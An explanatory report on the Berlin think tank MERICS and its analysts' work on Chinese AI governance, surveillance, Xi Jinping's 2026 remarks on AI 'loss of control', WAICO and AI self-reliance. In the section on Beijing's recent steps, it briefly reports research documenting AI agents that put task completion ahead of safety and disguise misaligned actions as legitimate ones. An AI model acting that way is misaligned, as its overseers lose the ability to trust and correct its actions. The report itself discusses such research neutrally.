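# MERICS analysts on China's AI governance and technology policy

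## The institute, its analysts and how they work

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a non-profit think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and what its politics, economy and technology mean for Europe. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, founded it in 2013 and is still its only shareholder. About 30 people work there, some 20 of them researchers. The foundation's *Ursula Noack becomes CFO at MERICS* describes it as Europe's largest research institute on present-day China. A handful of its analysts follow Chinese AI, and they write mainly for European officials, companies and journalists.

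Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist from the University of Trier, ran the institute for its first five years. Frank Pieke, an anthropologist from Leiden, succeeded him in August 2018, with Mikko Huotari as his deputy. The two approached China differently. In MERICS's *The path to a European perspective on China*, Pieke spoke of "understanding China on Chinese terms", while Huotari said that he starts from what China's actions mean for Europe and the world. Pieke resigned at the end of January 2020. MERICS cited differences of opinion about its strategic development but gave no details. Huotari has been director since. The institute's AI work has largely followed his approach, and many of the papers end with the consequences for Europe.

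### Who pays

Stiftung Mercator was the institute's sole funder until 2018, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board*. The foundation gave €33 million over the institute's first decade and has promised another €12 million for 2024 to 2028, or €2.4 million a year. MERICS put the foundation's share of total funding at 66 percent for 2023. The share fell to 52.6 percent in 2024, on a budget of just under €4 million, according to MERICS's *Transparency*.

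Governments have covered part of the difference. In 2024 the German government decided to give the institute €500,000 a year, and France and Japan support its research as strategic partners. That year's project sponsors included the German Foreign Office, the Chancellery, two other German ministries, the European Commission, two British government departments and three German foundations. The institute also had 56 paying members, 32 of them from the public sector. Members get privileged access to its research, and together contributed about €240,000, roughly 6 percent of the budget.

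Funding is harder to trace to individual pieces of work. The German research ministry funds the China Tech Observatory, the project behind much of the AI analysis. The overview lists the Foreign Office, the Chancellery, the Commission and the foundations as funders but omits how much they gave and which publications they paid for.

The independence rules in MERICS's *Governance* are fairly strict on paper. The institute refuses money from anyone who seeks to control the direction, content or findings of its research, keeps sole editorial control, gives priority to European funders, and does not lobby on specific legislation. But the Foreign Office is a sponsor, and the head of its Asia-Pacific division sits on the advisory board, which advises management on strategy. These rules protect findings better than they protect the choice of research topics, because a ministry that pays for three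 years of work on a subject has some say in what gets studied. None of this shows that a funder has ever changed a finding.

### The analysts

Three analysts write most of MERICS's work on AI. Rebecca Arcesati covers regulation and digital policy. Wendy Chang, a computer scientist, follows China's technology companies and their capabilities in AI and semiconductors. Antonia Hmaidi works on semiconductors, operating systems and internet infrastructure, as well as hacking and data science. Together they wrote the July 2025 report on China's drive for self-reliance in AI.

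Their roles have changed recently. In August 2025 Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who studies biotechnology, research collaboration and technology transfer, still headed the Science, Technology and Innovation program, with Arcesati as a lead analyst and Hmaidi as a senior analyst. By mid-2026, MERICS's *Digital China* listed Arcesati and Hmaidi as joint heads of program, Groenewegen-Lau as lead analyst and Chang as senior analyst. Colleagues join them on particular subjects. Altynay Junusova, whose field includes space and dual-use (civilian and military) technology, wrote an April 2026 report on AI in robotics with Chang and Arcesati. Katja Drinhausen, who heads another program, covers China's legal system and its social credit system.

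### Sources and methods

The analysts start from Chinese-language documents such as plans, draft rules, speeches, funding calls and company announcements. On MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Observatory's AI page, six of the seven "recent developments" posted around the start of 2026 cite Chinese sources, including the state news agency Xinhua and the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The analysts often print the Chinese term beside the translation, because official terms recur across documents and a change in wording can signal a change in policy. IGCC and MERICS's *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), a brief written with a University of California institute, does this with "military-civil fusion" (军民融合) and with the phrase for technological self-reliance (自立自强).

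The analysts supplement their reading with data and interviews. The institute's AI page charts monthly users of Chinese AI apps and the ranking of downloadable models, and the institute holds an annual conference for researchers who work with data on China. Plans show what officials want, but ministries and companies may later act differently, and user numbers and benchmark rankings go out of date within months.

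The China Tech Observatory brings these methods together. MERICS launched the three-year project on 26 September 2024 with around €460,000 from the research ministry, or about €153,000 a year, which is under 4 percent of the institute's 2024 budget (MERICS 2024). Hmaidi leads the project, which covers AI, semiconductors, green technologies, digital connectivity, biotechnology and quantum technology. It publishes free short analyses, graphics and a newsletter in English. At the launch, the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, called China "a competitor and systemic rival in science and research" and said the project would help Germany assess the risks of cooperation. MERICS says the project also aims to find areas where cooperation still makes sense.

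Researchers are also finding it harder to get information from China. The institute cited this as one reason for building networks of researchers into the Observatory, and in March 2025 Hmaidi published a comment on growing secrecy in Chinese science and technology. Personal safety has become a concern too. In June 2026 Drinhausen and her colleague Daria Impiombato helped run a workshop in Berlin on how researchers can study China without endangering themselves or their contacts. According to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026), scholars, journalists and people from industry took part, and MERICS published the resulting recommendations.

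### The 2021 sanctions

Chinese sanctions also hindered the institute's work for more than four years. On 22 March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS, in retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The ministry said those on the list "severely harm China's sovereignty and interests and maliciously spread lies and disinformation", as quoted in *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing* (Liu, 2021). MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would go on producing fact-based analysis.

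The sanctions barred those affected from entering China, including more than 30 analysts at MERICS, according to Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021). Thorsten Benner directs another Berlin think tank, the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), and had written with MERICS staff before. He called the targeting of a whole research institute "something entirely new". Hundreds of academics signed a statement supporting the sanctioned scholars, and the directors of European research institutes issued their own, SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021).

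Beijing seems to have reconsidered its sanctions on MERICS fairly soon. Lo reported in *China’s olive branch to sanctioned German think tank ‘poorly timed’* that a former Chinese ambassador met MERICS representatives in November 2021 and discussed easing the measures with them. The visit coincided with the EU's decision to renew its own sanctions, and the talks did not lead to any easing. In spring 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, but Table.Media noted in *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) that restrictions on MERICS continued. Huotari was able to travel to China again that July, which was at least a partial lifting, but it is less clear how far this extends to the rest of the staff.

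The ban was in force when the institute published its 2023 study of Europe's AI ties with China, and it had only begun to ease when the self-reliance report came out in July 2025. Staff therefore had to research both using documents, data and conversations held outside China or remotely.

### What critics object to

The *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, had attacked the institute well before the sanctions. In 2017 its reporters Qing Mu, Zhang Beixin and Cao Siqi (青木, 张倍鑫, 曹思琦) accused MERICS of politicising the study of China and complained that it refused interviews with "state media". The institute's head of communications told them that it was busy and that its work was aimed primarily at European and American media. The article also drew on Germans with no link to Beijing, including a China specialist at a Hamburg research institute who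 said MERICS had failed to build a wider network with Germany's other China experts. Less credibly, the Chinese scholar Wang Yiwei suggested in the article that the institute had American funding, though by its own account Stiftung Mercator was then paying for everything. A year later Qing Mu wrote that 80 percent of the commentary on China in MERICS publications was negative, and relied on an unnamed scholar to claim that the foundation was unhappy with the institute's work.

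Western observers have mostly placed the institute nearer the centre. Quartz's *Sanctions on EU academics point to worsening relations with China* called it a middle-of-the-road think tank. It has also had influence. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, credited a think-tank community "led by MERICS" with making politicians in Berlin more aware of China's authoritarian turn.

Tsimonis and Rogelja (2020) made a more searching criticism in *Narrating the China Threat*. They drew on the idea of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Their main example was *Authoritarian Advance*, a 2018 report by GPPi and MERICS on Chinese political influence in Europe. They argue that think tanks present China as a threat in three ways. Think tanks treat Chinese investments as directed by Beijing, overlooking the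 companies and local officials who make many of the decisions. They also treat disagreement among Europeans over China as damage to European unity, and they cast Chinese actors and their European partners as agents of a hostile order.

Tsimonis and Rogelja drew on some 200 reports that the European Parliament's research service had circulated to members between 2014 and 2018. Rogelja later told Turcsányi (2020), in *Presenting China as an existential threat further deprioritizes human rights*, that they had not cherry-picked, since the service had made the selection. But according to their own article, they then picked from that pool the reports that built a threat narrative. The study can therefore show how such a narrative works, but it provides little evidence of how common it was at MERICS or anywhere else. The two also accepted concerns about market access and technology transfer, and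 said that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei should not get a free pass.

None of the three main AI analysts worked on the 2018 report, which was about political influence. The objection still provides a fair test of their work. The test is whether they show case by case what a company or laboratory does, or infer it from the nature of the regime.

### Four concepts

The analysts use the term "party-state" throughout to mean the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as one system of rule. The term is well founded because the party's leaders set the aims that ministries and regulators turn into policy. In April 2025, for example, Xi Jinping used a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to call for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. But the term can suggest more unity than there is. Rogelja pointed out in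 the same interview that the centre supplies a plan and incentives, while much of the implementation varies with local actors and state-owned companies, which sometimes act against Beijing's interests.

China has so far regulated AI vertically, with separate rules for separate kinds of application. Regulators dealt with recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic content such as deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Under the 2023 rules, a public chatbot and its underlying model must pass a government review before release, which MERICS describes as a de facto licensing regime. Horizontal regulation puts many uses of AI under one broad law, as the EU's AI Act does. It also has supporters in China, including a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that published recommendations for a comprehensive law in August 2023.

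The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Such models are more often called "open source", but that term is less precise because developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled OpenAI's closed model o1 on reasoning tasks, and the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 percent in a day. Many Chinese companies now publish their weights. According to MERICS, they do this to win over developers and researchers abroad, and had room to do so because the leading American companies kept their best models closed.

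US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised processors, most of them American designs. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced processors and other key hardware for AI training, and in December 2024 it also restricted memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls affected more than chip sales. IGCC and MERICS found that American technology giants had cut back or halted AI research in China and that the British chip startup Graphcore had pulled out, while China's leaders became more committed to self-reliance, a goal they had set long before the controls.

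## China's AI rules, surveillance and global ambitions

In May 2023 MERICS summed up its view of China's early AI rules in the title of a comment, "China outpaces Europe in regulating generative AI – on CCP terms". The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023), published a few weeks earlier, gives reasons for a similar view. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that April, while the EU was still working out how to fit ChatGPT into its AI Act. The CAC could move fast partly because nobody in China could challenge broad restrictions. It also had a political motive, and its draft required generated content to "reflect core socialist values". But the article suggests that democracies could learn from parts of the draft, such as the duties to label generated content and protect personal data.

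Other observers, among them Euronews (2023), also thought China the stricter of the two that spring, but they were comparing drafts. Interconnected's *EU, China, US* quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, as finding the final rules of July 2023 much less strict than the April draft. The Diplomat article also questioned how long Chinese AI could thrive under a party so intent on controlling information. It has continued to thrive under these rules, and DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot AI have since released some of the world's strongest open-weight models.

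### How a chatbot reaches the public

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must satisfy the CAC both before launch and while the service runs. It must obtain its training data lawfully and respect intellectual property, then file its algorithm in the CAC's registry and submit the service to a security assessment. The April 2023 draft required an assessment of every new product, but the final rules require one only for services that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only in-house.

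After launch, the provider is responsible for what the chatbot produces. The output must not undermine state power or discriminate against users, and the provider must protect their personal data. Labelling became compulsory in September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Rolls Out Mandatory AI Labeling* (2025). Business Standard explains that providers must attach a visible label to generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one, such as a digital watermark, in the file's metadata.

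Much of the detail in China's AI rules comes from technical standards. In a chapter for di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), Arcesati describes these as a possible basis for binding requirements. The process usually starts with a voluntary guide, which lets officials and companies try out a requirement before anyone has to meet it. In January 2026, for example, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a practice guide, followed by a draft standard for grading AI applications by security risk. The draft also covers physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Standards can also be hard to follow from outside because different bodies draft the national, local, industry and military ones, as Tom Abram explained in a 2026 interview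 with ISDP, a Stockholm institute.

Lawyers call China's vertical approach "small-incision" legislation, a term used in The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. It builds on existing cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. Two of the newest measures, both from April 2026, cover AI companions and ethics reviews. The final text on AI companions is softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children, according to aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The draft of the ethics measure, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, told companies and universities to set up or hire ethics committees to check that a technology did not endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order.

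| Subject | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File the algorithm; limits on using it to schedule gig workers |
| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | File the algorithm, label content, correct false information |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Security assessment before public release; responsibility for output |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on generated content |
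| Ethics review | Issued April 2026, on trial | Ethics committees, in-house or outsourced |
| AI companions | July 2026 | No virtual partners for minors |

China still has no broad AI law. Sheehan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that the country's targeted rules were laying the groundwork for a "capstone" law. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have since drafted versions, which Emmie Hine, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, compared in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). The drafts differ most over who is liable when AI causes harm. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law would hold the maker of an underlying model fully liable if it knew, or should have known, of misuse. The team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to prove they were not at fault, and would also fine companies at least twelve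 months' wages for retaliating against whistleblowers. A Nanjing University group would divide liability according to fault and control. None of the drafts has official status, but Hine points out that a 2019 scholars' draft resembles the privacy law China adopted in 2021.

### Surveillance and the social credit myth

MERICS analysts see the same rules as an instrument of political control. In her chapter, Arcesati writes that the party-state has long prioritized censoring and curating information, and that its binding rules on recommendation engines and AI-generated content reflect this. She also says that biometric surveillance of particular groups has accompanied "egregious human rights abuses" in China. Her source is an investigation of patents for tracking Uyghurs, which names Huawei and the facial recognition company Megvii, among other firms.

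AI can also weaken the party's control. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* describes a government that wants facial recognition and economic growth from AI but fears what chatbots might tell people. This helps explain why China's earliest AI rules dealt with content.

In December 2025 Chang and Junusova wrote for MERICS that China's new Web ID tightens government control of online activity. It is an identity scheme, not an AI system. The Ministry of Public Security completed the rules in May 2025, and they took effect in mid-July. According to China Media Project, each user who signs up receives a "web number" linked to their personal information, and the ministry says that signing up is voluntary. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, counted more than 80 apps, including WeChat and the shopping platform Taobao, that began trials within days of the first draft in 2024.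 A law professor at Tsinghua University warned that the scheme's real purpose was to control what individuals say online, and censors then suppressed the criticism.

On a more favourable reading, the scheme limits what companies can learn about their users. Bongiovanni explains in *Centralised Chinese digital identity* that an app receives only an anonymous code, while the ministry knows whose code it is. The data-policy analyst Tom Nunlist argued in PYMNTS's *China's Data Watchdog Proposes Digital ID Rollout Amid Expert Backlash* that such a design would stop companies from tracking their customers for profit but still let the state monitor people. Users already had to prove their identity to open an account on WeChat or Weibo, so the state could already trace them, but now one ministry holds the link between a person and their accounts on many apps. How much this adds to the ministry's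 power will depend on whether people can go on refusing the ID.

MERICS has also challenged exaggerated accounts of Chinese surveillance. China has no nationwide social credit score for citizens. Its authorities run a patchwork of blacklists, company compliance records and local pilot schemes, much of it with little advanced technology. The blacklists include people who ignore court orders to pay their debts. Western media have often described social credit as an AI system that gives every citizen a single score, and Vincent Brussee, who worked on the subject at MERICS, spent several years correcting this picture.

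Arcesati later argued in her chapter that such misconceptions about Chinese surveillance "played a role" in the EU's ban on AI-driven social scoring. She supports the ban, calling it a "rightful rejection" of practices that endanger human rights, but objects that, with so little knowledge of China in European institutions, this rejection became a barrier to almost any engagement on AI. Her claim that misconceptions influenced the ban is plausible, but her evidence is thin. She cites only one piece by Brussee, from August 2021, four months after the European Commission had put the ban in its first draft of the AI Act. Showing what the drafters believed about China would require their own papers or testimony.

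### Xi Jinping on losing control

On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave the keynote. According to the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control".

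Arcesati analysed the speech a few days later in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists. She was struck by the term "loss of control" (失控), which she takes to mean the risk of AI systems going wrong. Xi had warned about emerging technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January, but this was his first known mention of the risk for AI in particular, and it was public. Her point rests on the Chinese wording, because the ministry's English summary does not contain the phrase.

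Xi had already called for these remedies in April 2025, when he asked for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", as quoted in Beijing Review. The change in July 2026 was to name the danger.

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Part of her evidence is that "controllability" (可控), a term used in Chinese AI policy for years, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She also cites an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech, which uses a broad notion of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Western safety debates focus instead on the existential risk from superintelligence.

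She also gives evidence for the other side. Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). An inherent risk would lie in the system itself, and she reads the phrase as one sign that he may be concerned about flaws in how models are designed.

Two earlier documents show how the language had been changing. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee that set reform policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In September 2025 China issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reports that the national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The framework is voluntary. Its suggested safeguards include a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during development and logs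 of what it does in use, according to Geopolitechs's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

In December 2025 Arcesati saw both documents as signs that the party might be moving beyond its early focus on censorship to a wider set of risks. But the framework also illustrates her later caution about words. One passage she quotes, on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, is about people getting hold of dangerous knowledge, which can happen even when a model works as instructed. Other parts come closer to the concern of safety researchers. According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), even the first version, from 2024, dealt with autonomous behaviour that could rival human control.

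Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group read the speech more hopefully in the same forum. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only out of duty, but this time Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, China has to take up concerns that other governments share if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

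Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China focused more on what officials would do next. She expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, though Xi also repeated his support for open source. Sheehan did not take part in the forum, but his 2024 essay for Carnegie, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had dated the change to well before the speech. Arcesati cites it in her chapter as evidence that the Chinese debate was widening. She is therefore closer to Sheehan than her doubts about Xi might suggest, but she questions how far experts' thinking has reached the top leadership.

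The leadership may also have had AI-enabled cyberattacks in mind. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Chinese officials had asked for access without success. In the ChinaFile discussion a month before the speech, Arcesati said the prospect of such a tool being used against China was likely to worry the leadership deeply. Chinese security companies such as 360 were meanwhile trying to build comparable tools. If this is what the leadership fears, "control" is largely a matter of national security, and a government can pursue it by speeding up AI development as well as by slowing it down.

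### What Beijing has done since

China had taken some relevant steps before the speech. On 29 June 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, called for better systems of AI testing and certification. In *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), Trivium China took this to mean that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases". Two weeks later Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the authorities had begun building a safety test for large models. The test covers problems such as data leaks and false output, which are quite different from the risk of a system escaping its operators' control.

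Most of the measures that followed over the summer were similar to earlier ones. On 29 July the CAC published a draft law against cyberbullying that would also make online services monitor AI-generated content, according to Conventus Law. IAPP's *China rolls out new AI governance, data protection measures* reports that financial regulators told firms to get high-risk uses of AI approved by their risk committees and to file with the CAC any models that serve outside users. Officials have also been writing rules for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, to ensure that the user still makes the decisions.

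In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI, as quoted in Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Press accounts that month tended to support Arcesati's reading. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers who mostly see AI as powerful but governable. The Swiss journalist Pejakovic wrote in *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* (2026) that party cadres worry more about staying in power than about human extinction.

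The best evidence against her view came in November. Officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI models from development to deployment, with legislation to follow, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. The reports describe the plan, which has no published timetable, as one of the most comprehensive efforts anywhere to deal with AI escaping human control.

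Schaefer's forecast of tighter rules looks sound so far, although the controls on releases that she expected are still mostly plans. Arcesati had said it would be key to watch whether the speech led to more technical safety research or to tighter control of industry. On present evidence, the tighter control is more visible. China does have safety research to build on. According to aisafetychina, Chinese scientists have documented agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones, which is alignment research as researchers use the term. In December 2025, Arcesati wrote that such work had not yet led to binding standards. If the November plan produces a compulsory test for such behaviour, her doubt will be much harder to sustain.

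### WAICO

Xi also presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, at the conference. China had proposed it at the previous year's conference, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, although CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the 29 as countries of the Global South.

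WAICO's stated purpose is to promote AI development, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and coordinate rules and standards. Alongside WAICO, Xi pledged that over five years China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Thome noted in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) that little is known about how WAICO will work. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it may mostly group together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

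In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati discussed the question of control but not WAICO. Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries onto China's AI stack, the layers of chips, software and models that make up an AI system. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, which mostly disappointed, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced.

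Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 is more alarmed. He expects WAICO to make state control of information look normal, because an organisation that trains officials and sets standards gradually shapes what governments accept. He calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. Blablová thinks China's norms are more likely to spread through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could do some good if it led to stricter safety testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to misuse than Western ones.

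The economist Alicia García Herrero sees a commercial weakness in the strategy. Open-weight models spread quickly because anyone can run them, but that also makes it hard for their makers to charge for them. China could supply much of the world with AI while its own companies earn too little to keep competing.

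## China's drive for self-reliance in AI

In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for "independent and controllable" (自主可控) AI, a shift from earlier official documents, which had still called for international cooperation. Three months later, *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) assessed the country's progress. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi divided the AI stack into chips, the machine learning frameworks that developers use to build models, and models with their applications. Their main finding is that direct state support is heaviest for chips and lightest for models and applications. Large technology companies, chiefly Huawei and Baidu, develop the frameworks.

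The analysts explain this pattern largely by which technologies the United States can deny China. US export controls restrict chips but can hardly restrict the leading frameworks, which anyone can download. Model developers need less help from the state because they have private money and can build on published research.

### Chips

The government's main instrument is the "Big Fund", which has invested in the semiconductor industry since 2014. Its three phases amount to 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan, or about €80 billion in all. Officials intended the second phase for weak points in the supply chain, but much of the money in the first two phases went to front-end manufacturing, in which factories form circuits on silicon wafers. The results are mixed. The well-known chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup collapsed, while SMIC became China's most advanced maker of processors.

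Huawei designs the Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the early ones until US restrictions that began in 2019 ended the arrangement. Huawei now relies on SMIC, and Chang and colleagues, drawing on an earlier MERICS report, put its access at up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity. Partly because of this access, they thought other Chinese designers were unlikely to become real competitors. That forecast soon looked too firm, because by December 2025, in MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Chang was describing the designer Cambricon as an emerging competitor. Analysts expected Cambricon to ship about 143,000 units that year, according to Taipei Times (2025).

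The 2025 report also states that Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. The H20 was then the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there. The source is a Reuters story from May 2024, too early to cover a full year's sales, so both numbers are estimates at best. The US government put Huawei's maximum output for 2025 at 200,000 advanced AI chips, which suggests a scale similar to the report's figure for Huawei.

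Huawei's chips were also less useful than their specifications suggested. Large models constantly move data in and out of memory, so AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Chinese companies could not yet supply it, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled it from South Korea before the controls took effect. Developers had also written most AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and were reluctant to move them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei's chips crashed often and at random, and a model that ran on one generation of Ascend needed significant changes to run on the next.

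### Frameworks

A framework saves developers from writing a model's basic operations from scratch. The two leading ones, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from American companies, and most Chinese developers prefer them to Baidu's PaddlePaddle or Huawei's MindSpore. Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, and found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

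Counting search results is a weak measure. The analysts searched on a single day, 1 April 2025, and the count does not show how many people use the software or how seriously. PyTorch and TensorFlow are also older and have had longer to accumulate projects. But Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so a search there should have favoured it. Huawei's own conduct is better evidence. It joined the PyTorch Foundation as a premier member in 2023 and still writes extensions that let PyTorch and TensorFlow run on Ascend chips, which it would have less reason to do if developers were switching to MindSpore.

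### Models

DeepSeek greatly reduced the computing power needed for a leading model, mostly by combining existing techniques. One is a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. DeepSeek also found a way to store less information about earlier text, used less precise numbers during training, and wrote its own scheme for passing data between processors. The company said it trained R1 on just 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Others think it had access to many more, and the French foreign policy institute IFRI noted doubts about the company's figures.

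Serving R1 to large numbers of users proved harder. In February 2025 the Chinese benchmark group SuperCLUE tested 18 platforms that offered the model. Many responded slowly, stopped mid-answer or gave no answer. Two American companies, Perplexity and Together AI, did best. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to advanced chips. Chips probably explain part of it, but the test took place only weeks after R1's release, when Chinese hosts were still rushing to meet sudden demand.

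Local governments give developers vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of computing power. Even Shenzhen, the most generous city, caps the total at 500 million yuan a year, which is tiny compared with the Big Fund. The report's main finding therefore holds for funding. But the state also helps model developers by keeping foreign chatbots out of the market, and in January 2025 it launched an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. In 2024 IGCC and MERICS had even described a "whole-of-nation" approach to foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie other products.

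### Idle data centres and cautious investors

Chang and colleagues were not sure China could keep up this pace. Companies and local governments had built data centres so hastily that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. American venture capital in China had fallen from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, and experienced investors warned privately that state money could slow innovation. The analysts also questioned whether Beijing would keep supporting open models. At its April 2025 session, the Politburo had toned down the usual language about openness, and some DeepSeek employees were reportedly under travel restrictions.

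Groenewegen-Lau had been gloomier that April in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*, arguing that DeepSeek was an exception in a system that was driving private investors away. DeepSeek's money had come mainly from its founder's hedge fund. Venture capital investment in China fell by 32 percent in 2024 to $33 billion, compared with $51 billion in Europe and $178 billion in the United States. China was producing about two "unicorns" (startups worth at least $1 billion) a month, 40 percent of the American rate. He expected the number of unicorns to keep falling as the state took over more investment decisions.

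The July report raised the same concern about state capital but listed ample funding among China's strengths. It cited 715 AI deals in 2024, worth $7.3 billion, more than in any other Asian country. The two views are compatible if AI was attracting money that other technology startups were not. Investors have since become keener. Fortune (2026) reported that stock market listings in Hong Kong were at a five-year high, thanks partly to the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu and the chip designer Biren. These listings let early investors cash out, which Groenewegen-Lau had thought was becoming too difficult. They are weaker evidence about his main forecast, because companies that go public now started years ago.

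### From models to factories and clinics

Under its AI+ policy, China aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, public services and other sectors. A plan from August 2025 sets a target of 70 percent "penetration" for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that the plan gives no way of measuring penetration. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

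Her comment appeared in February 2026, shortly before China adopted its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. She expected AI to feature throughout the plan, along with massive support for semiconductors. She was less sure that the spending would pay off, because many AI companies were struggling to make a profit and local governments were short of cash. She would judge success by productivity per worker, a better measure than the number of robots installed. She had raised similar doubts about health care in MERICS's *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish*. Beijing wants AI to be common in primary care by 2030, but primary care is weak and underfunded, and in her view the leadership expects technology to fix what are really financial and institutional problems.

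Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the published plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". By contrast, the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasised the priority the plan gave to using AI across the economy, which is closer to what Arcesati had forecast.

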